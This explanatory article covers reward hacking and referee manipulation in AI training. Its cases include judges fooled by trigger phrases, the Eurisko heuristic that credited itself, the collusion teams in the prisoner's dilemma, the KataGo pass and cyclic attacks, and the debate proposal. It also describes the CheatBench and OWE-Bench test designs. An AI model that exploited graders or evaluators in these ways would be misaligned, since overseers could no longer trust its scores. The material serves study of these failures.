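# When competitive AI training rewards manipulating the referee instead of beating the opponent

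## What a referee does in a training game and what counts as manipulating it

In competitive training, a machine learning program improves by playing games or contests and earns a reward for winning. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this method led to play beyond human expertise in Go, chess and poker, and researchers now also apply it to language models. The players are the programs or models that earn the reward. The referee is whatever turns the play into a result, and it can be a rules program, another model or a person. Because the reward depends only on the result, a player can earn more of it either by beating the opponent or by manipulating the referee.

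### From the verdict to the reward

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual steps to train language models on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The model receives a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and names a move. A rules program reads the move, updates the position and passes the turn. When the game ends, the program scores it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm compares this score with the model's recent average in that game from the same seat (first or second player). Moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win as first player counts for less. The algorithm then makes whatever the model wrote in better-than-average games more likely and whatever it wrote in the others less likely. Liu and colleagues ran 400 rounds of these adjustments.

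This cycle doesn't evaluate individual moves, so a blunder in a won game becomes slightly more likely and a good move in a lost game slightly less likely. Over thousands of games, these errors largely cancel out. Random refereeing mistakes also cancel out, but if the mistakes always favour the same behaviour, training strengthens it just as it would good play.

Liu and colleagues used self-play, in which a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, as when one chess program plays both White and Black. Their games were also constant-sum, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player gains only what the other loses. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (2016) uses a total of one. In the simplest case, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If the rewards are 1 and −1, the total is zero and the game is zero-sum.

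A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other players and the referee do. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best response is paper. But if the referee mistakes the player's scissors for paper, scissors earns just as much. The textbook definition, which Zhang and colleagues give, mentions only the other players' strategies, because game theory treats the payoffs as given. In training, the referee has to work out the payoffs, and any errors become part of the game that the player learns. Whether fooling the referee is then the best response depends on how much effort it takes compared with honest play.

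### Three ways to win

The most welcome way to win is to play better. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line that convention allowed only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, quotes an AlphaGo developer as saying that Go players first thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and its success did not depend on a referee's error.

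A player can also win by exploiting a weakness of the opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used a game between two simulated humanoid robots in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. They trained a new blocker against a runner that was no longer learning. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the new blocker, although it did worse against the ordinary one. Seeing the contorted body had been disrupting the runner's control program. The referee was still right to award the new blocker its wins, because the runner had not crossed the line in those games.

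The remaining way to win is referee manipulation, which means exploiting an error or loophole in how results are decided. For example, a quiz contestant might begin a wrong answer with "The correct answer is", and the model judging the quiz might accept it because of that phrase. A win counts as manipulation if a referee who applied the intended standard correctly would not have awarded it. Such a referee would reject the quiz answer but would still award AlphaGo and the blocker their wins, even though the blocker's win showed no skill at blocking.

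The test assumes that a verdict can be wrong even when nobody can overturn it. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) recounts how the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made this point about games and courts. In a game, the score is whatever the scorer announces, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and that rule gives everyone else grounds to criticise the ruling. A wrong verdict is harder to undo in training than in sport, because the reward has usually changed the player before anyone reviews the game.

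### When the written rules and the intention part

The test depends mostly on the "intended standard", and people can disagree about what that is. Suppose a laboratory trains two models to collect coins on a large grid. The written rules let either model ring a bell to end the game, and whichever holds more coins then wins. The designers added the bell only to save time once the grid was empty. One model learns to pick up the nearest coin, ring the bell and win by one coin to nil.

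Under the written rules this is a fair win, because the referee counted correctly and the opponent could have rung the bell first. Judged by the designers' intention it is manipulation, because they wanted the model that collects coins better and the win doesn't show which model that is. The written rules matter more in a tournament that publishes them, since the entrants relied on them, but the intention matters more in training, where the designers reward wins only to get the skill. Anyone who alleges referee manipulation should therefore say which standard they are applying. The best-known dispute over this concerns the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports 250 games, in 247 of which KataGo passed and lost.

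The same difficulty arises in the wider study of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. They place this trick and AlphaGo's famous move on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that no objective method separates the good solutions from the bad.

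Auditors still have to decide what counts as manipulation. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, counts an exploit only when an agent carries out an action whose purpose is plain from the commands themselves, such as editing the program that collects the scores. It records ambiguous cases separately and left eleven borderline ones out of the count, including cases where agents took measurements during development through an edited copy of the checker. Because some cases stayed unsettled even with full logs and a written definition, results from such audits are best read as counts of clear cases.

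### Rules programs, model judges and human raters

A judge here is a referee that forms an opinion, such as a language model or a human rater, rather than a rules program that checks fixed conditions. Its verdict is wrong if it disagrees with the ground truth, which is the correct answer or result, established independently of the judge. For example, the ground truth for 17 × 6 is 102. A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, so a judge that accepts 5 of every 100 wrong answers has a rate of 5%. Its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, so a judge that rejects 14 of every 100 correct answers has a rate of 14%. Both rates also apply to rules programs. In a constant-sum contest, a referee that gives the win to the wrong player makes both errors at once, because it also denies the win to the player who should have received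 it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, set out how these rates affect training. Let an accepted answer earn 1 and a rejected one 0. With a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 20%, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and correct ones 0.8. Common training methods compare a model's answers with one another, so only the gap matters:

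gap = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

If the errors are random, theory predicts that the model still learns, but more slowly as the gap shrinks. It learns nothing when the gap is zero and gets worse when the gap is negative.

The calculation fails once a player can cause the error at will, so a low error rate is then little reassurance. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi report, the checker for some arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". The model learned to produce the trigger and eventually solved only 0.6% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate checker.

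Rules programs apply their conditions the same way every time, and they typically fail because the conditions are not quite what the designer meant. If the conditions are too narrow, the program rejects good work. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers, mostly because of the form in which the model had written them. A program can also reward the wrong thing because its conditions are too loose. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the points on the screen as the reward. The trained boat circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and scored about 20% higher than human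 players without needing to finish the race.

A rules program can also contain the wrong rules. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games for training, and they point out that code that runs may still implement a different game from the one described. They therefore had a second model, from a different family, write the same game from the same description without seeing the first version. They ran both programs from identical starting points and discarded the game if the outcomes ever differed. This check catches coding errors but not loopholes in the description, because both programs would reproduce them.

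Model judges can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but this flexibility tends to make them accept wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another model in their survey was stricter, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Some model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. A judge that scores well on a fixed set of answers can still be easy to fool in training. Huang and colleagues found that some judges with extra training in checking answers did better on such a set but were easier to fool once a model was learning from their verdicts.

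Human raters judge by what they can see and understand in the time they have. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp objects by people who watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. The raters saw the scene from only one camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem without changing the raters, by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates attacks on the evaluator itself, such as exploiting a judge's blind spots, from attacks on its surroundings, such as camera tricks and rewriting tests.

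People are also vulnerable in a way that a fixed program isn't, because their standards can change. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system that earns its reward by satisfying users and nudges them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users' approval is then sincere, so whether this counts as manipulation depends on which preferences the designers meant to serve, those before the nudge or those after it.

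### Why a win rate cannot show progress

In self-play, a player's results cannot show whether it is improving or merely fooling the referee. Li and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game the average reward over both seats is always zero, however well the model plays. Liu and colleagues used a slightly more informative measure, matching their model against its own version from 16 training steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Their training also raised one model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5. The win rate stayed near one half because the opponent improved too, but it would also have stayed there if both versions had been learning the same way to fool the referee.

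Training a program against its older versions only partly ensures that its wins reflect real improvement. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that a program may repeatedly beat its last version without any general improvement, like a player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a common precaution: OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones, so that it would not forget how to beat them. But all those games had the same referee, so a version that discovers a flaw in the scoring will beat every past version that lacked the trick, and its record will look like a leap in skill. To distinguish manipulation from skill, the trainers need a measure from outside the game, such as the reasoning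 tests that Liu and colleagues used, whose answers no player can influence.

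## Early tournament programs that won through the scoring rules

Programs were winning contests through the rules for deciding results long before anyone trained language models by self-play. In the three tournament cases below, none of the winners owed its place to a miscount, so whether they manipulated the referee depends on what the organisers meant to reward.

### A distant move in noughts and crosses

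*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes a tournament held at the end of a graduate AI course that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students' programs played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on an unlimited board, with five in a row to win. Most searched ahead through possible moves. One was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, in which a computer makes many variants of a network, keeps the most successful and copies them with small random changes.

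The network took the position as input and output the coordinates of its move. Because a coordinate on an unlimited board can be any size, the network's output units had an exponential response, which turns a small range of signals into a huge range of numbers. If such a unit raises e (about 2.7) to the power of its signal, a signal of 2 gives a coordinate of about 7 and a signal of 14 gives about 1.2 million. A modest change inside the network could therefore shift its move from the middle of the play to a very distant square.

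The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include each new move. A board with a million squares on each side has a trillion squares, far more than a 1997 computer could hold. The opponents ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match under the tournament's rules. Evolution selects for wins however they come about, so it soon favoured networks that made a distant move straight away.

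A tournament needs some rule of this kind, because otherwise a losing program could save itself by crashing. But the rule also treated running out of memory as bad play. The case resembles that of the contorted blocker that disrupted a runner's control program, since the faulty software belonged to the opponents, and Lehman and colleagues classify it as a software bug rather than a badly chosen goal. The runner did fail to cross the line, though, whereas no program here had got five in a row.

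The win probably stands under the written rules, because every square exists on an unlimited board, even though Lehman and colleagues call the distant moves "nonexistent". But if the tournament was supposed to find the best player of five in a row, the win was referee manipulation, because the crash gave a referee no evidence of which program played better. Lehman and colleagues say the trick won often but don't give a count.

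### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. In 1981 he tried it on Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits and then fight one another. In his 1983 account, *EURISKO*, Lenat wrote that each ship had about 50 design parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the designs largely decided them.

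Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to arrive at a similar fleet, and most of the human entrants had also settled on one. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules of thumb for the next alteration. Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that it ran about 10,000 such battles. Each morning Lenat weeded out the rules he thought poor. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the eventual win and Eurisko 40%.

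The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile launchers. In a typical tournament battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank 5 of the enemy's 20, leaving 81 ships against 15. The next exchange left 70 against 11, and two exchanges later the fleet had 46 ships and the enemy had 1.

Some details of Eurisko's fleet exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Most of the ships also carried a single laser purely to absorb damage. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by someone who ran some of the tournaments, describes what looks like the same trick, in which the rules weakened a lone battery of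 weapons in steps but would have removed one of several batteries outright.

The oddest ship was based on a lifeboat that had been the only survivor on its side in a simulated battle, because it was so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. Lenat took a ship of this kind to the tournament and needed it only in the final. There, he told his opponent that if Lenat's side were losing, he could leave that ship alone in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs and restart the battle, as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

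The organisers banned repairs for 1982, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. They also changed other rules and, Lenat told Johnson, published the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's designs were now illegal or worthless, but its more general rules of thumb still applied, including one that favoured designs close to, but not at, an extreme. The new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour. It won too, and the last opponent again resigned without firing a shot. Lenat does not mention the 1982 fleet destroying its own damaged ships, a detail found in a popular version of the story.

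Lenat also told Johnson that the organisers had asked him to stay away and had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. His word is the only evidence for this. In his 1983 account, he still looks forward to that year's tournament, so the request probably came after he wrote it. He did not compete again.

Lenat readily called Eurisko's discoveries loopholes and doubted that they had much to do with real naval design. He saw nothing wrong in that, since his aim was to win the tournament, and for most of the fleet his defence is good. The published rules were the only standard the entrants had for a good fleet of imaginary spaceships. Under those rules many cheap ships were better than a few expensive ones, and every other entrant could have built them. The crew of 101 was also legal, but it is harder to defend, because the game's designers can hardly have wanted two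 spare people to cancel a hit.

The threat of endless repairs is harder to defend. It relied on a gap in the rules about when a battle ends, and would have protected the losing side from defeat no matter how badly its fleet had fought. If the final was meant to show which fleet fought better, a win obtained by this threat counts as manipulation. No referee had to rule on it, because the opponent gave up.

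Eurisko also produced a much clearer case of manipulation outside the tournament, in its own scoring system. The program gave each rule of thumb a worth of up to 1,000, depending on how useful it had been. One new rule quickly rose to 999. Lenat found that whenever another rule produced a promising conjecture, the new rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The score was supposed to measure useful discoveries and the new rule had made none, so its rise can't pass for good play under bad rules. Lenat fixed this by putting a small part of the program's code where the rules could not alter it.

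### Southampton's team in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated game around 1980. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

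Graham Kendall and two colleagues organised a rerun in 2004. Every program played a long series of rounds against every other, and the highest individual total won. Rogers, Dash and colleagues at the University of Southampton describe their winning entry in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007). They entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival teams, report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the tournament had 223 entries.

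The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each Southampton program opened with a fixed sequence that identified it as a leader or a helper. In one version of the tournament, moves sometimes came out wrong, which could garble the signal. The team therefore used an error-correcting code, which spread a four-move signal over seven moves so that one mistake could be corrected. Rogers and colleagues calculated that, with one move in ten going wrong, two team members would recognise each other 72% of the time, compared with 53% for a plain three-move signal.

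After the opening, a helper that recognised its leader cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Helpers cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders. Leaders played an ordinary strategy against outsiders, which for the overall winner was tit-for-tat.

A small example shows why ranking by individual totals rewards this. Suppose ten rivals all play tit-for-tat and a team enters one leader and two helpers. Each pair meets once for 200 rounds, and the example ignores any points lost to the opening signals. Two programs that cooperate throughout score 600 points each. The leader scores 1,000 against each helper, and the helper scores 0. A rival that meets a helper loses the first round and then defects to the end, so it scores 199 points to the helper's 204. The right-hand column gives the totals if the team had entered three ordinary tit-for-tat programs instead.

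| Program | Total with helpers | Total if all thirteen play tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Each rival | 6,398 | 7,200 |
| Each helper | 2,640 | 7,200 |

The team gets 13,280 points in total instead of 21,600, but only the leader's score matters for first place. The helpers raise that score by 800 points and lower every rival's by 802. A single match is not constant-sum, because both players gain from cooperating. But only one program can take first place, so lowering every rival's score is worth as much as raising the leader's.

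In the version without errors, Southampton programs took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside Southampton, which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then always defects, scored 100,611. Slany and Kienreich, whose own more forgiving program finished seven points behind it, attributed its success to the helpers, since it wasted little time cooperating with them. The helpers therefore also affected how the other entrants ranked.

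Southampton won fairly under the written rules. The organisers had invited researchers to enter more than one program, and Slany and Kienreich report that the call for entries explicitly allowed programs to work together. Some people still objected. One commenter on *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD*, an online discussion (kliuless, 2004), doubted that the method was in the spirit of a game that assumes every player wants to win.

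The objection applies more to what people concluded from the result than to the entry itself. *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university's announcement, quotes a team member as saying that their solution beat tit-for-tat. But the overall winner played tit-for-tat against every outsider, and its advantage came from the helpers. The ranking was a sound test of teams, but it gave little evidence about which strategy does best among independent players, the question that Axelrod's tournaments had made famous.

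### What the organisers could have changed

In the noughts and crosses tournament, scoring a crash as a draw would have rewarded losing programs for crashing. A better rule would have required each move to fall within, say, a hundred squares of an existing mark. This would hardly have affected honest play, because a mark a million squares away doesn't help complete a row of five.

The Traveller organisers could have dealt with the endless battle by setting a time limit and scoring unfinished fights. In the draft, Housman complained of games that had run to 550 rounds without a result and proposed both changes, with the win going to the side that had lost the smaller share of its fleet's value. Housman also proposed that a lucky roll of the dice should always hit a small craft, and that a hit should destroy a lone turret battery outright. Such repairs close only loopholes that somebody has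 already used, and Eurisko's second win shows how little that can achieve. The designers might have found more loopholes by running a search like Eurisko's on the new rules before publishing them.

Limiting entries, the obvious remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, did not stop teams of programs from winning in 2005, when the organisers allowed each institution 20 programs. Southampton again won the version with errors, by 5%, and a leader with 20 helpers, entered by Slany and Kienreich, won the version without errors. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, with 18 outsiders and one move in ten going wrong, a leader with only two helpers won 86% of tournaments.

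Changing the ranking does not reliably remove a team's advantage. If matches within a team did not count, the leader in the example would average 600 points a match and its rivals 533, because the helpers would still lower the rivals' scores. Ranking teams by their average would put the example's team last, with 4,427 points per program. But in the simulations with errors, a team of five averaged more per round than the best outsider (2.35 points against 2.22), because its members kept cooperating with one another while other programs began retaliating. The surest rule is to admit only the one program that each entrant nominates. In the example, the leader and the ten rivals would then tie on 6,000 points.

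The 2005 event had a separate league that allowed one program per entrant. Such a league works only if the organisers know who is behind each entry, and they can't rely on spotting collusion in the play. Slany and Kienreich at first suspected two low-scoring programs in that league of helping the winner, then noticed that the same two had also helped the pair's own program without any arrangement. They also proved that no general procedure can detect collusion in every case, even from the programs' source code. In 2004 they had tested the organisers' vigilance by submitting extra programs in the name of an invented Romanian student, with a few deliberate mistakes in the covering email, and the organisers accepted the programs.

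## The Go program that beat KataGo by ending the game early

In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues released the first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They had trained a program that almost always beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even though a novice could easily beat the new program. It won by getting KataGo to stop playing when the scoring rules favoured its opponent. Go players and the researchers soon disagreed about whether this counted as winning at Go.

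### How people and programs count a Go board

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones stay where they are placed unless the opponent captures them, which is done by filling every empty point next to a connected group. Each player tries to wall off more of the board than the other. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row normally end the game.

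By then, some stones are usually stranded in the opponent's territory. Under American Go Association rules, the players try to agree on which stones could not escape capture if the game continued, and they remove these "dead" stones before counting. If they can't agree, they play on or call a referee. Players rarely capture dead stones during the game, because both can see that the stones couldn't escape. Under Japanese-style scoring, playing a needless stone in one's own territory also loses a point.

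This procedure is hard to automate because it takes some skill at Go to tell which stones are dead. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp presents on his web page *The game of Go*, don't require that judgment. Players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that connects, directly or through other empty intersections, only to their own stones. Empty areas that touch both colours score for neither player.

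Suppose White has walled off 100 points, with five lone black stones inside. Human players would remove the five stones and give White all 100 points. If the 95 empty points form one connected area, the Tromp-Taylor rules give White nothing for them and give Black five points for the stones. White can prevent this by capturing the stones before passing. Capturing them doesn't lower White's score, because a white stone scores the same as an empty point in White's territory. Tromp's page includes an optional amendment that lets players agree on which stones are dead, but without it the board is scored as it stands.

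### How the new program made KataGo pass

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and it normally combines the network with a search that tries out possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits, it plays better than any human.

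The researchers trained their program, called an adversary, against fixed versions of KataGo that did not search or learn from their losses. The adversary's network started with random settings and first faced a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. Training took 20.4 days of graphics processor time, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

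*Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, shows the games. The adversary claimed one corner and let KataGo wall off the rest of the board. It then scattered weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary's corner counted in full because it contained no KataGo stones. The scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the empty points around them.

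KataGo passed because its network evaluated the game as already won. After KataGo's last move, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its average winning margin at about 135 points. KataGo was in fact one move away from losing by about 86 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that such positions were too unlike those in KataGo's self-play games, where its opponent played sensible Go. A neural network can evaluate such positions, since the adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly.

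The adversary beat the newest KataGo network in 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) when KataGo did not search, but in only 15.3% of games when KataGo searched with 8 visits. When the researchers let the adversary simulate KataGo's search exactly, it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at all from 32 visits. The trick therefore failed at search levels well below those KataGo needs for superhuman play. The first version of the paper had claimed a win rate above 80% at 64 visits, according to the summary quoted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), an Online Go Server forum discussion.

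The adversary had learned very little Go. *Human games*, another page on the researchers' website, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a board with 361 intersections. It had also specialised in one opponent. As it continued training against the newest KataGo network, its win rate against the earlier version it had first trained against fell to about 22%. Without search, that earlier version also lost every game to a much cruder program, which placed stones at random and passed whenever a second pass would win.

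### A technicality or a mistake

Many Go players thought that the researchers had beaten the scoring rather than KataGo. One forum member wrote that "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". Others pointed out that every set of rules on the Online Go Server lets players remove dead stones, so KataGo would have won the same games there. KataGo would also be tedious to play against if it had to capture every dead stone before the game ends. Another objection is that hardly anyone who wants strong play runs KataGo without search.

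The researchers replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The rules varied from game to game in KataGo's training, and the network received them as input. The test used modified Tromp-Taylor rules. No set of rules was more common in training, but KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that these made up only a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10–20% ignoring minor differences. The researchers had also switched off optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier to suit human opponents.

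The modified rules used in the test removed dead stones from any area that its owner could not lose even by passing for the rest of the game. KataGo's territory in these games was not that secure, so the scattered stones stayed on the board. This exception may have contributed to the mistake, since KataGo would have seen training games in which it could safely ignore stranded stones, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

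The effect of search supports the researchers on this point. When KataGo's search reaches a finished game, it uses the actual result under the rules in force. If KataGo had been playing by human rules, more search would only have confirmed that it could pass. With more search, however, KataGo stopped losing this way, so passing was a mistake by its own standard.

But the critics were right that this doesn't make the adversary a good Go player, and Wang and colleagues did not claim that it did. They wanted to show that a strong program could have a weakness that was easy to exploit, and they cited the adversary's losses to amateurs as evidence that it had found one. The win stands under the written rules, but it is referee manipulation if the aim was to find the better player. A human referee would have awarded the large area to KataGo. The same distinction applies to the distant moves that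 crashed programs in the noughts and crosses tournament.

People had found similar tricks without training a program to find them. In the forum discussion, a former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled a cheater who provoked a bot into passing too early and repeated the trick from several accounts.

### The attack that captures stones

To check that passing caused the losses, the researchers changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when every legal move left was inside its own completely secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But the change made KataGo play on in games that were long decided. It also created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones and the right play is to pass. The modified KataGo couldn't pass in these standoffs, and another adversary learned to set them up.

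The team then repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, gradually adding search. This took far more computation, about 14% of what KataGo's training had used, and produced what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead and leads KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, the adversary began the encirclement at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

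This adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games against the original at ten million visits. It captures the ring during play, so the capture doesn't depend on how dead stones are scored at the end. The cyclic attack therefore exploits the opponent rather than the referee, like the robot blocker that disrupted a runner's control program.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot on KGS, another Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The cyclic adversary still lost to Wang, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

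In the forum discussion, one member wrote that they would love to see a "true" attack on KataGo but doubted it was possible. By 30 November 2022, the same person had added a note about a new version of the paper with much better attacks.

### Attempts to defend Go programs, 2022–2024

*Early adversarial training* notes that one hand-written restriction easily stopped the pass attack, but the cyclic attack was harder to stop. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network at 32 visits. After further training against the updated networks, however, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with the ring on one side of the board instead of in a corner.

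Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries defeated all of them. The first defence was Wu's method. An adversary trained against KataGo's December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, 27% at 65,536. Another adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network, which had been trained on more attacks.

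For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but a newly trained one still won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program. It used another variant of the cyclic attack. Learning to resist one variant did not reliably help KataGo resist the next, although a human would see little difference between them.

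The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small neighbouring patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but cyclic attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to evaluate such rings of stones correctly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later found that a network combining both designs evaluated recorded cyclic positions more accurately, though this is an easier test than facing an adversary trained against the network.

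Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack", which involves no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network. Like the pass attack, it exploits a rule, but most versions of human Go also forbid such repetition, so nobody needs to doubt the referee's verdict.

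### A correct count and the wrong winner

The program that scored the pass games applied the Tromp-Taylor rules correctly, yet it rewarded an adversary that a novice could easily beat. Checking the program's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, and neither would testing it on ordinary games between strong players, who capture dead stones when the score depends on it. The program's score differed from a human's judgment in positions that sensible players seldom produce, and the adversary was rewarded for producing them.

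One remedy is to let play continue after the passes, as KataGo's published rules already do for Japanese-style scoring. Two passes lead to two more phases of play. In the second, each move earns a point of compensation, so players can capture dead stones without losing points. A rules program can then count the board without having to determine which stones are dead. Under such rules, the early pass would not have ended the game, and KataGo could still have captured the scattered stones.

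Another fix is to stop rewarding passes. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their tasks, includes Go positions that the agent must win against KataGo, and it counts only KataGo's resignation as a win. The pass adversary would have gained nothing under that rule, because KataGo rated its own chances of winning as high until the end. But the rule makes KataGo the referee, so an agent could also win by causing KataGo to wrongly evaluate its position as lost.

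## Critics that won AI debates with false objections

KataGo's referee was a rules program that counted the board. For many tasks that people want AI to do, no rules program can decide the result, and a person may be unable to check the answer either. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models for such tasks through a game in which two players argue in front of a judge. They were encouraged by Go, where even a novice can tell which of two strong players is better by letting them finish a game and counting the score, and they hoped that debate would similarly help a judge tell which argument is better.

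### The debate game

Both players see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, a person in the original proposal, reads the exchange and picks the player who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one player's win is the other's loss. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

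One example in the proposal is a question about where to go on holiday. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate early might have picked the wrong place. The debate should end only when neither player can say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

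The argument that debate favors honesty rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a player who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and self-play should push both players towards the truth. Each player also chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

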